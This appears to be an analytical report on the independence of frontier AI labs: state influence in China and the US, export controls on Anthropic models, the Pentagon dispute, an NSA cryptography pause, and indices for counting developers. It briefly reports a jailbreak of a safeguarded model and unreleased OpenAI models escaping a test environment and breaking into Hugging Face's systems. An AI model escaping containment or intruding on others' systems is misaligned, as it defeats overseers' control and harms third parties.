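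The 2024 price war in AI is weaker evidence of the labs' independence than it looks, because a state can have goals besides profit. Beijing wants AI used across the economy, and cheap models help. It has also shown that it will intervene in price wars it dislikes, as in 2025, when the market regulator called in Meituan, JD.com and Alibaba's delivery business over their subsidies for takeaway meals. The AI price cuts may have continued partly because the government did not object to them.

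Differences in strategy are better evidence of independence, since a central planner would be unlikely to order them. DeepSeek gives away its weights, while ByteDance has kept its best models closed. ByteDance also reportedly barred distillation, which American companies accuse the other five of using. When DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, Alibaba released a competing model on the first day of the Lunar New Year holiday and said it beat DeepSeek's V3. Alibaba also competes with Moonshot, which it partly owns. Zhipu and MiniMax have sold shares to the public in Hong Kong, while DeepSeek's founder kept control through two huge funding rounds.

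More companies are also starting to build their own models. Osawa, in *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*, describes three large ones from other parts of the technology industry. A government limiting the work to a few national champions would be unlikely to have encouraged this while advanced chips were scarce.

The Chinese state does not always act as one body. The internet regulator handles chatbots and has intervened over chips, the commerce and science ministries handle exports, the NDRC handles foreign takeovers, and cities invest in the companies they favour. These bodies have different aims, and a lab told to avoid Nvidia's chips will find it harder to build the world-leading model that other officials hope for. The October draft may differ from the July discussions because the companies, or ministries sympathetic to them, argued successfully for looser rules, as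 Milhaupt and Zheng's account would predict. Alternatively, officials may just have been considering a range of options in July.

Officials also depend on the labs for much of what they know. According to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), the internet regulator was checking in September 2026 whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had relayed customers' requests to Claude, as Anthropic alleged. If the regulator learned of the practice from a foreign company, it knew little about what the two labs were doing, even though it had approved their chatbots. A government can forbid something without understanding it, but it would need to know what each of six research programmes was doing to run them as one.

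### Power held and power used

Beijing has something like what UK merger law calls material influence over all six labs. It can decide a few matters outright, such as a sale to a foreign company. It could probably get its way on most others if it tried hard enough, including prices, research plans and hiring within China, but there is little sign that it tries.

State direction can be latent, meaning the state holds the power but doesn't use it, or exercised. The Commission's test in the CGN case treats the two alike because it is based on what the state can do. If its coordination criterion were applied to private companies, all six labs would fall into one group, along with nearly every other large company in China. A test based only on orders already given would count the labs as six independent developers on most matters, but it wouldn't show how quickly that could change.

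Alibaba went through such a change in November 2020, when the authorities stopped the stock market listing of its financial affiliate, Ant Group, two days before it was due. The listing was worth more than $34 billion. Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, had recently criticised financial regulators in a speech. The following April, the market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for abusing its market position. In September 2020, Alibaba would have looked like a company that ran its own affairs, because the authorities already had the power to stop the listing but hadn't yet had a reason to use it.

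Even a small chance of an order matters a great deal to people who want several developers so that one can refuse what another accepts. Suppose that each of the six labs, left alone, has an even chance of refusing some dangerous request, and that each decides separately. The chance that all six comply is 1 in 64, or 1.6 per cent. Now let d be the chance that Beijing orders them all to comply, and assume that they obey. The chance that nobody refuses is

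d + (1 − d) ÷ 64

Suppose each of six labs would comply with a request half the time if left to decide for itself, and let d be the chance that the state directs all six to comply. If d is 10 per cent, all six comply 11.4 per cent of the time, about seven times as often as if d were zero. Three labs that no one could direct would all comply about as rarely, 12.5 per cent of the time. When a lab sets the price of its API, d is probably close to zero, and the six labs count as six independent developers. When the army wants something in wartime, d might be close to one, and the six count as little more than one.

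A crisis could also cut foreign customers off from all six at once. The October draft does not restrict API access, but in a conflict over Taiwan, Beijing might order the labs to stop serving hostile countries. A company that used Qwen through Alibaba's API and kept Moonshot's API as a backup would then lose both. If it had downloaded open versions of the two models beforehand, it could still run them on its own machines.

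## American labs under government orders

In June 2026, the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two most capable models. The Chinese government isn't publicly known to have forced any of the six Chinese labs to withdraw a frontier model after release. The question of whether labs are independent of their government therefore applies to American labs as well as Chinese ones.

### The June export controls

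On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards meant to stop people from using it for hacking. Anthropic considered Mythos too good at hacking to give to the public. Within days, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, or way around the safeguards, and used it to obtain information that could help in a cyberattack. Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak.

Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, reconstructed what happened next from interviews with people on several sides. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a scheduled call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos because of the danger to the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent that day and added that he was worried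 about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including other labs' models.

On Friday, the government told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or take the models off the market. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had received no earlier warning. The Commerce Department gave it 90 minutes and then imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so Anthropic needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person. American export rules also count giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the controls covered foreigners living in America and, as the German broadcaster DW noted, Anthropic's foreign employees.

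Anthropic had no quick way to separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without notice.

The controls lasted 18 days. The Commerce Department lifted them on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, The Next Web reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day, so the 1 July release at the centre of the dispute over Moonshot's Kimi K3 was a relaunch. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a fragile truce.

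Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to block unsafe models. In a comment quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), it asked for a transparent process set out in statute.

### Amazon's part

Amazon's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, but a phone call from Amazon's chief executive led to the withdrawal of Anthropic's best models. None of the signs of material influence that the CMA looks for would have revealed that Amazon could affect Anthropic in this way.

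But the call gave Amazon little power to steer Anthropic. Jassy raised a worry about the whole industry, and the government chose to act against one lab. Amazon also sells Claude to its cloud customers, so the controls reduced its sales. Jassy did not need a stake in Anthropic to make the call. He could reach the Treasury secretary because he runs Amazon, and the head of any large company whose researchers had found the same flaw could probably have made the same call.

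Amazon's stake in Anthropic gives it a financial reason to keep quiet about the company's failings, yet it reported this one within days, first to Anthropic and then to officials. That is mildly reassuring for people who want companies to expose each other's problems. But Amazon also makes rival models, and it might treat misconduct at Anthropic differently from a technical flaw.

While Anthropic's two models were unavailable, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX could still sell theirs, so customers who also had an account with one of them could keep working. DW reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. OpenAI had to slow a launch, whereas Anthropic lost products that customers were already using.

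### Anthropic against the Pentagon

The export controls came during another dispute, between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War. The Pentagon began using Claude in 2024 and signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic in July 2025. Anthropic's terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered that the department's AI contracts include a term allowing "any lawful use". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) reports that on 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and that Anthropic refused on 26 February.

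The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's first response, which went far beyond ending a contract. On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, ordered every federal agency to stop using its products permanently, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

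Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all defence contractors, so the ban, taken literally, would have stopped them from renting Anthropic the machines that run Claude. Anthropic's dependence on a few suppliers gave the government a way to threaten its survival without owning shares in the company or signing a contract with it.

The Pentagon had made separate designations under two statutes, so Anthropic had to challenge them in two courts:

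| | Designation under section 3252 | Designation under section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Early ruling | Judge Rita Lin blocked it on 26 March | The court refused to suspend it on 8 April |
| Main ruling | Lin struck it down on 27 August | The court upheld it by 2–1 on 25 September |
| Further appeals | The government appealed the March order on 2 April | Anthropic was considering further review in September |

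In March, Lin found that the department was punishing Anthropic for criticising it in the press, which she called "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation" (quoted in NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*). In August she wrote that the government's record was slim. The Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after designating it a risk, which Lin thought inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Axios expected the government to appeal that ruling as well. It is unclear whether either side has filed a new appeal since.

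The Washington court considered a narrower measure, which excluded Claude from the department's own supply chain. The majority found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in the department's systems was a security risk covered by a 2018 procurement law. It held that weighing the risks of new technology was the secretary's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

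The best argument for the Pentagon is that an army can't rely on a supplier that might object to a lawful operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Lin gave this uncertainty too little weight. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But if declining a contract term can also make a company an official security risk, it stands to lose more than the contract by refusing. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, makes a related complaint, that the ruling leaves contractors unsure what counts as a risk.

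The courts protected Anthropic unevenly. Lin's first order came within a month of the ban and let the company keep doing business with federal agencies. The Washington court did not rule until late September. On 6 March the Pentagon had ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days, by 2 September, so even a victory in that court would have come 23 days too late to prevent the removal.

The exclusion that survived covers the Pentagon's systems and the work contractors do for the Pentagon. Anthropic could afford that loss, since the whole $200 million contract was worth less than 1 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The original ban could have cut Anthropic off from most of its computing power.

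The Pentagon could manage without Anthropic too. In May it announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Davidson and Hadshar had pointed out that a government with several suppliers can drop one it dislikes, as the Pentagon did when Anthropic refused its demand. The refusal therefore couldn't keep the military from using AI for the two purposes Anthropic objected to, but the lawsuits put the Pentagon's demand on the public record.

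### Reviews and promises

Ten days before the June controls, Trump had signed an executive order on early government access to AI models. Under the order, developers can choose to give the government their most powerful models for up to 30 days before public release, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). In August the administration reviewed the detailed framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but did not publish it. Fortune (2026) quoted Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump in September to release the text.

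The reviews may be less voluntary than the order implies. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". He doesn't name the models, so it is hard to tell whether the government treated the labs alike.

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, the SpaceX lab that makes Grok, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, notes that the accord also refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Amodei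 told reporters it was only a start.

The accord had no deadlines until the six companies met officials on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. These include monitoring to ensure that models do not "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", in the White House's words, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and each company also aims to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

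Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline. Each lab can still decide what to build and release. But if several labs hired the same auditor, they would all be exposed to whatever it missed. Amazon and Microsoft, which also make models, did not sign.

### The pause in cryptography research

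The NSA breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. Over the summer and autumn of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the agency that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. VandeHei reports that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

The NSA then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this research and to limit any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency. Faisal (2026) relayed this account from the New York Times in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* and noted that neither the agency nor the companies had publicly confirmed it.

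Accounts of what the labs did next conflict. Wheatley (2026), citing a Reuters report, writes in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* that Anthropic stopped in October, and Google and OpenAI in November. But he also dates the order to the start of December, after all three had supposedly stopped. VandeHei says it is unclear whether every lab complied.

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and the companies had reported them to the government. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. The companies did not mention a pause. They argued that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries, but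 two labs that had paused and wanted to resume might make the same argument.

The companies acknowledged consulting the government on what to disclose and when. The White House circulated their statement alongside one from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who linked the companies' conduct to the promises in the September accord. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes these as coordinated statements that followed a week of mixed messages, which had unsettled the markets. Three days before the statements, eight technology companies had jointly backed the NSA's call for faster encryption upgrades.

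The discoveries illustrate why separate labs are useful. Because two labs found weaknesses, neither could count on keeping them secret, and the government had more than one source of information. If all such research moves into teams that coordinate with the NSA, that agency, which also has an interest in reading other countries' messages, will have much more influence over what the public learns. "You never know whether it is the sword or the shield," the security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters.

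According to Wheatley, the NSA is considering going further by requiring security clearances for this research and demanding to see any new code-breaking discovery first. Critics say foreign employees could lose the right to continue their own work while labs in other countries carried on.

### Rules, orders and voluntary agreements

Four kinds of action can make several labs behave alike or stop one of them from doing what it wants, and they affect separate decisions differently:

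| Kind of action | American example | Effect on separate decisions |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | California's SB 53 | Each lab makes its own choices within the same limits |
| Order to one lab | June's export controls | One lab loses a decision, and its rivals keep theirs |
| Order to all labs | None confirmed, though the cryptography request comes close | All the labs lose the same decision at once |
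| Voluntary coordination | The September accord | Labs act alike, but each can still leave |

A general rule and an order to all labs can cover the same companies, but the rule leaves each company more to decide. Under SB 53, each large developer writes its own safety framework. A lab that receives an order to stop a line of research can only obey or resist.

Whether complying with a request is voluntary depends on what happens to a lab that refuses. The NSA reportedly made a request. If the labs did stop in different months, that fits separate decisions better than a single order. But all of them had seen the government ban Anthropic in March and force its best models off the market in June.

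Suppose the government makes a request to three labs, each with a 50 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all three comply is 12.5 per cent (0.5³). Now suppose the government punishes one lab for an earlier refusal, and each lab's chance of refusing the next request falls to 20 per cent. The chance that all three comply rises to 51 per cent (0.8³). Punishing one lab would therefore give the government much of what it could get by ordering all three to comply.

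Voluntary coordination does less damage to independence as long as labs can easily leave. A signatory could abandon the accord without breaking the law, although it might lose favour with the White House. A lab can also hold back on its own, as Anthropic did in November when it delayed training its next model.

The joint statement on cryptography is harder to classify. Two rivals chose to publish it together, which is voluntary coordination, but they decided what to disclose in consultation with a government that had reportedly asked them to stop the research.

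### Washington and Beijing compared

To a foreign customer, the American and Chinese governments look much alike. Woodward and Rogoyski call them "producer states", which have shown both the legal power and the will to decide which countries may use frontier models. A German bank that relied on Fable 5 in June 2026 lost it as suddenly as it would lose Qwen if Beijing ordered Alibaba to cut off foreigners.

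When the European Commission assessed Chinese state companies in the nuclear case, it asked whether the state could coordinate competitors' conduct, and it did not require proof of an order. If the NSA persuaded three competitors to stop the same research, the American government can coordinate labs too. Anyone who extends this test to private Chinese labs and groups them together on that basis should be prepared to group the American labs as well.

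Both governments use both law and informal pressure. Washington used export controls and procurement statutes against Anthropic, but the accord has no legal force and the cryptography pause reportedly began as a request. Beijing has combined formal reviews with informal guidance. Its intelligence law also lets it demand help in secret, which goes further than anything Washington used in these cases.

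Court review is the clearest difference between American and Chinese labs. Anthropic sued the government, won against one designation and lost against the other, and kept criticising official policy. No Chinese lab is publicly known to have brought a comparable case against Beijing. But American courts protect labs less when national security is at stake. In April the Washington court referred to "an active military conflict" when it refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation. Courts also have little to review when a lab agrees to a request, and the June controls ended through negotiation.

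The two governments differ less in how much they disclose. Anthropic's lawsuits revealed what the Pentagon had demanded, and the company could publicly announce that the export controls had ended. But the administration did not publish its review framework, and the labs' warnings about encryption stayed secret for months. Beijing announced its Manus decision in a single line, and Bloomberg's reporting revealed its travel restrictions.

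Neither government has clearly been more restrained in using its power over AI labs. Washington has forced two released models off the market and, if VandeHei is right, has blocked others. Beijing approves every public chatbot before launch and has intervened more than Washington in who may travel, which chips labs buy and whether founders may sell their companies.

In the calculation for the six Chinese labs, d was the chance that the state orders all of them to comply and they obey. For American labs, d is probably lower on most matters, because Anthropic refused the Pentagon in February and still listed at a valuation of $1.5 trillion in November. Jack Ma's experience would discourage a Chinese founder from trying the same. The gap looks much smaller on cryptography, because at least some American labs seem to have done what the NSA asked without a public fight.

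## How the cases compare, and the count each definition gives

A government order, a lease and a block of shares can each limit a developer's independence, but they rarely limit the same kind. The table shows which of the three kinds each one limits.

| Tie | Limits separate decisions? | Limits separate survival? | Makes them fail together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI, 2023 | Yes, heavily | Yes, OpenAI could not run without Microsoft | Yes, Microsoft's products used OpenAI's models |
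| Microsoft and OpenAI, late 2026 | Somewhat | Yes, but less than before | Yes, to an unknown degree |
| Microsoft and Mistral, 2024 | No | No | No known link |
| Microsoft and Inflection, 2024 | Hardly | Yes, Inflection lost the team that built its models | No known link |
| Amazon and Google with Anthropic | Somewhat, through supply more than shares | Yes | Partly, through shared data centres |
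| SpaceX and Anthropic | Potentially, from early 2027 | Yes, while machines are scarce | Partly, through shared data centres |
| Investors in several labs | Hardly | Somewhat, when a lab needs new money | Yes, in a market crash |
| Training on a rival's outputs | No | No, though progress may slow | Probably, to an unknown degree |
| Beijing and the six Chinese labs | On a few matters now, on most if it chose | Potentially | Yes, on political questions |
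| Washington and the American labs | On a few matters | Potentially, as the March ban on Anthropic showed | Yes, if one order covers several labs |

Merger law is mainly about companies' decisions, so it would not count distillation as a tie between developers. But distillation may be the tie that matters most to a bank that wants a backup model with different flaws.

### Ties that look alike

In 2023 OpenAI rented all its compute from one competitor, whereas Anthropic now rents from four. Counting ties would make Anthropic the less independent company, but its extra suppliers reduce its dependence because no single one could shut it down, as OpenAI's could.

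SpaceX's contract with Anthropic is about as large as Google's, but it gives SpaceX more power to threaten Anthropic, because SpaceX can end it on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

The dollar value of a stake is also a poor guide to the power it brings. Amazon's $161 billion holding in Anthropic carries no ordinary vote. Alibaba paid about $800 million for its stake in Moonshot, and if those shares carried proportional votes, it had more formal say over Moonshot than Amazon has over Anthropic.

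Lineage varies too. Distilling a rival's model is a looser tie than starting from its weights, which may also pass on hidden traits.

### Conduct as a check on paper rights

Contracts and share registers can understate or overstate one company's influence over another. Microsoft had almost no votes at OpenAI when it helped to bring back Sam Altman. It also failed to stop, or chose not to stop, a ChatGPT product aimed at Microsoft's own business customers. A developer's actions are a useful check, but only some are informative. An act is good evidence of independence if someone with power over the developer wanted the opposite.

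Anthropic became a new case on 30 November 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, revealed in an essay that it had delayed training its next model. He presented the essay as a sequel to one in September that called for slower AI development (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The delay applies to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text. It is to last at least six weeks, from November to January, according to a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic wanted the time to protect its model weights better and to improve the model's alignment, or how reliably it behaves as its developer intends. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision.

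OpenAI had also paused training on its own that summer, but after an accident. In July, some of its unreleased models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Altman said the breach forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The pause lasted two weeks, Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune.

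Both labs acted against strong commercial pressure. In the July statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Amodei put the American leaders no more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay could use up a good part of any lead Anthropic has. The delay is therefore fairly strong evidence that Anthropic can resist competitive pressure.

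It is weaker evidence that Anthropic can resist its suppliers, because they had little reason to object. Google, Amazon and Microsoft collect their minimum payments whether or not Anthropic trains anything, and all three would like their own models to catch up. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms in February was a harder test, since the government wanted the company to accept them and punished it for refusing.

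Acting separately is also different from changing the outcome. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. By that estimate, each week of delay postpones them by between a third and half of a day.

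The estimate is small partly because Anthropic kept doing research while it held back the training run, so it doesn't isolate how much one lab can achieve. Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop its successors. Lifland expects that this practice, if it continued throughout the period when AI speeds up its own development, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. He expects a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, to delay it by about two months. The effect depends much more on what a lab holds back, and for how long, than on the fact that it paused.

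Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, criticized earlier slowdowns on similar grounds, telling Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions".

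In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable." He bases his case for acting alone on the spread of good practices rather than on the days gained. He says that when recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies become more interested in it. If he is right, one independent lab can change more than Lifland's figure suggests, but only if its rivals choose to copy it.

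### Fourteen developers under five rules

Take fourteen developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX in the United States; Mistral in France; and Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu in China. The list is generous, and a strict definition of the frontier would remove most of them. Five rules can decide which of them to merge:

- Legal control: one developer holds most of the votes in the other, or one owner holds most of the votes in both.
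- Material influence: there is good evidence that one can affect the other's policy.
- Shared essential supplier: both would lose compute that they couldn't quickly replace if the same company stopped supplying it. A developer with its own data centres counts as its own supplier.
- Model lineage: one developer's models probably learned a good deal from the other's, through shared weights or large-scale distillation.
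- One state: the same government can give both of them orders.

If a rule joins developer A to B and B to C, all three go into one group. In the table, developers with the same letter in a column belong to the same group, and a dash means the developer is not grouped with any other.

| Developer | Legal control | Material influence | Shared supplier | Lineage | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | – | – | A | – | A |
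| Anthropic | – | – | A | A | A |
| Google | – | – | A | – | A |
| Meta | – | – | – | – | A |
| Microsoft | – | A | A | A | A |
| OpenAI | – | A | A | A | A |
| SpaceX | – | – | A | – | A |
| Mistral | – | – | – | – | – |
| Alibaba | – | B | – | A | B |
| ByteDance | – | – | – | – | B |
| DeepSeek | – | – | – | A | B |
| MiniMax | – | – | – | A | B |
| Moonshot | – | B | – | A | B |
| Zhipu | – | – | – | A | B |
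| **Number of groups** | **14** | **12** | **9** | **7** | **3** |

Defining independence by legal control merges no developers on the list, but it determines which names get their own entry. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, so they share one entry. When Cen and colleagues mapped the industry, they likewise had to decide whether Google DeepMind was separate from Google or from its parent, Alphabet. Listing all three separately would bring the count to sixteen without adding a new lab.

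The material influence column combines two pairs of developers, and both pairings are open to challenge. The CMA's finding about Microsoft and OpenAI dates from March 2025, before the companies loosened their contracts. No regulator has published a ruling on Alibaba and Moonshot, and later investors have probably reduced Alibaba's share. Counting the developers in each pair separately brings the total back to 14. A stricter reader might instead decide that Amazon, Google and SpaceX each have material influence over Anthropic through their supply contracts, which have grown enormously since the CMA reviewed them. Those four would then form one group, and the count would fall to nine.

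In the supplier column, Microsoft and Amazon supply both OpenAI and Anthropic, while Google and SpaceX supply Anthropic. Belfield's 2024 proposal for regulating frontier AI used a looser version of this grouping, in which regulators would have to deal with the largest technology companies and "those in 'compute partnerships' with them". That grouping produced separate blocs when each lab had one main partner, but it no longer does. Meta is a borderline case because it signed a $10 billion contract with Google's cloud business. Treating that contract as essential would reduce the count to eight.

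The supplier count also depends on how far up the supply chain you look. TSMC does about 90 per cent of the advanced packaging that joins an AI chip to its memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, according to *Artificial Intelligence*. If the essential supplier is TSMC, the American labs and Mistral form one group. The Chinese labs join that group if they need Nvidia's chips, as DeepSeek apparently did when training on Huawei's failed, and the count is one. If the Chinese labs can all manage with Huawei's chips, they form a second group around Huawei, and the count is two.

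The lineage column rests on accusations by American companies, which outsiders can only partly check. Rejecting all these accusations and counting only shared weights would give 13 groups if Microsoft has built its own models on OpenAI's, and 14 if it hasn't.

Only the state column puts Meta and ByteDance into any group. It is the simplest column to fill in and perhaps the easiest to misuse, because it counts labs under the same government as one on every matter, including prices, even though neither government is known to give orders on prices.

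The counts depend as much on which labs are listed as on which definition is used. If the list includes only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the three labs that had topped the GPQA Diamond leaderboard by April 2025, the five definitions give counts of 3, 3, 1, 3 and 1. The lineage definition no longer groups Anthropic with OpenAI, because they were connected only through Chinese labs that had learned from both.

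### When every tie counts

That last result shows a weakness in the method, known in cluster analysis as chaining. The longer list puts Anthropic and OpenAI in one family because DeepSeek and Moonshot allegedly learned from both companies' models, even though neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to have trained on the other's.

The problem gets worse if a single tie of material influence, shared supply or lineage is enough to merge two developers. Microsoft is linked to OpenAI, Amazon to both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Anthropic to Google, SpaceX and the five Chinese labs that it accuses of distillation. That puts eleven of the fourteen developers in one group, leaving out only Meta, Mistral and ByteDance. Counting a shared government as a tie adds Meta and ByteDance. Mistral is then linked through Microsoft, which holds €15 million of its bonds, worth under 1 per cent of the company. Even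 without the bonds, Mistral would be linked through ASML, which owns about 11 per cent of it and makes the machines used to produce the other developers' chips.

A count of one makes no sense for most purposes. Google cannot tell Zhipu what to do, although the chain between them has only two links. Influence also weakens with each link. If each company could change the next one's decision a fifth of the time, influence would carry through three links 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2).

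One remedy is to require a direct tie between every pair in a group. Under the lineage rule, Anthropic could then share a group with DeepSeek or Zhipu but not both, because neither DeepSeek nor Zhipu is known to have trained on the other's models. OpenAI could pair with only one of Microsoft, DeepSeek and Moonshot. The lineage count would rise from seven to twelve. But the rule doesn't determine whether DeepSeek or Zhipu belongs with Anthropic, so two careful people could reach the same count with different groups.

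Another remedy is to look for clusters with many ties inside them and fewer between them. Cen and colleagues did this with their map of about 4,500 organisations, using the Louvain algorithm. OpenAI and Microsoft were in one cluster, Anthropic and Amazon in another, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance in a third. Google, Meta and Mistral were the leading developers in three more. This grouping of ten of the fourteen developers into six clusters is a believable picture of the industry.

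However, the clusters are loose, since about 55 per cent of the ties ran between them, including the well-documented ties between Google and Anthropic. Cen and colleagues built the map from English-language web pages, so it gives more weight to companies that announce many partnerships. A press release about a shared product can add one tie, the same as a lease that a lab needs to stay in business.

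### Counting by size

The remaining methods avoid a yes-or-no decision about merging. The simplest is the effective number, the number of equal-sized developers that would be as concentrated as the real ones:

effective number = 1 ÷ Σs²

Here s is each developer's share of the total, written as a fraction. For four developers with equal shares, the effective number is 1 ÷ (4 × 0.25²) = 4. If one has 70 per cent and the other three have 10 per cent each, it is 1 ÷ (0.49 + 0.03), or about 1.9. The effective number also equals 10,000 divided by the Herfindahl–Hirschman index.

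The same formula can take account of the size of the groups in the table of fourteen. Each developer gets a share of one fourteenth, and each group gets the total share of its members. Under the supplier rule, one group has six members and eight developers stand alone, which gives 14² ÷ (6² + 8 × 1²) = 196 ÷ 44, or about 4.5. For the five rules in order:

| | Legal control | Material influence | Shared supplier | Lineage | State |
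|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 14 | 12 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Effective number | 14 | 10.9 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 2.3 |

The effective number is lower still because it counts a group of eight differently from a group of one. It describes the lineage column better than the count of seven does, since most of the fourteen are in a single family.

Published estimates use real shares in place of equal ones. *Artificial Intelligence* measured concentration at several points in the AI supply chain, and its figures convert as follows:

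| What the shares measure | Period | Index | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, by frontier models produced | 2025 | About 490 | About 20 |
| Developers, by use on OpenRouter | July 2026 | 1,149 | 8.7 |
| Countries, by frontier models produced | 2023 | About 2,977 | 3.4 |
| Countries, by frontier models produced | January to July 2026 | About 5,539 | 1.8 |
| Cloud companies | 2025 | 1,410 | 7.1 |
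| Makers of high-bandwidth memory for AI chips | 2025 | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 2025 | 8,100 | 1.2 |

OpenRouter is a service that passes customers' requests to many companies' models. American regulators treat a market as highly concentrated above 1,800 points. By that standard, AI developers look competitive on the first two measures, but their home countries do not.

### Why the index by country is so much higher

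Part of the gap between 490 and 5,539 comes from comparing different years. The country figure covers only 23 models, and the paper marks it as provisional. A split of 16, 6 and 1 among three countries would give 5,539, and moving one model from the first country to the second would lower it to about 5,200.

In 2025, the last full year, 79 of the 164 models were Chinese and 68 were American. The country index for that year is about 4,040 if the other 17 models came from many countries, and about 4,150 if they all came from one. Either figure is still more than eight times the developer index for the same year.

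The rest of the gap between the country index and the developer index comes from squaring the shares. Suppose a country produces a fraction S of the world's models, split equally among k developers. It adds S² to the country index but only k × (S/k)², or S²/k, to the developer index. If every country had eight equal developers, the country index would be eight times the developer index. The two figures for 2025 therefore fit a world of about two and a half equal countries with eight equal developers in each.

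The two figures measure different things, so neither corrects the other. The developer index treats all the labs in one country as separate, while the country index applies the state rule to real shares and treats them as one. A foreign government can use the high country figure to judge how many other governments could cut off its supply, but the figure is of very little use for predicting whether DeepSeek will undercut Alibaba.

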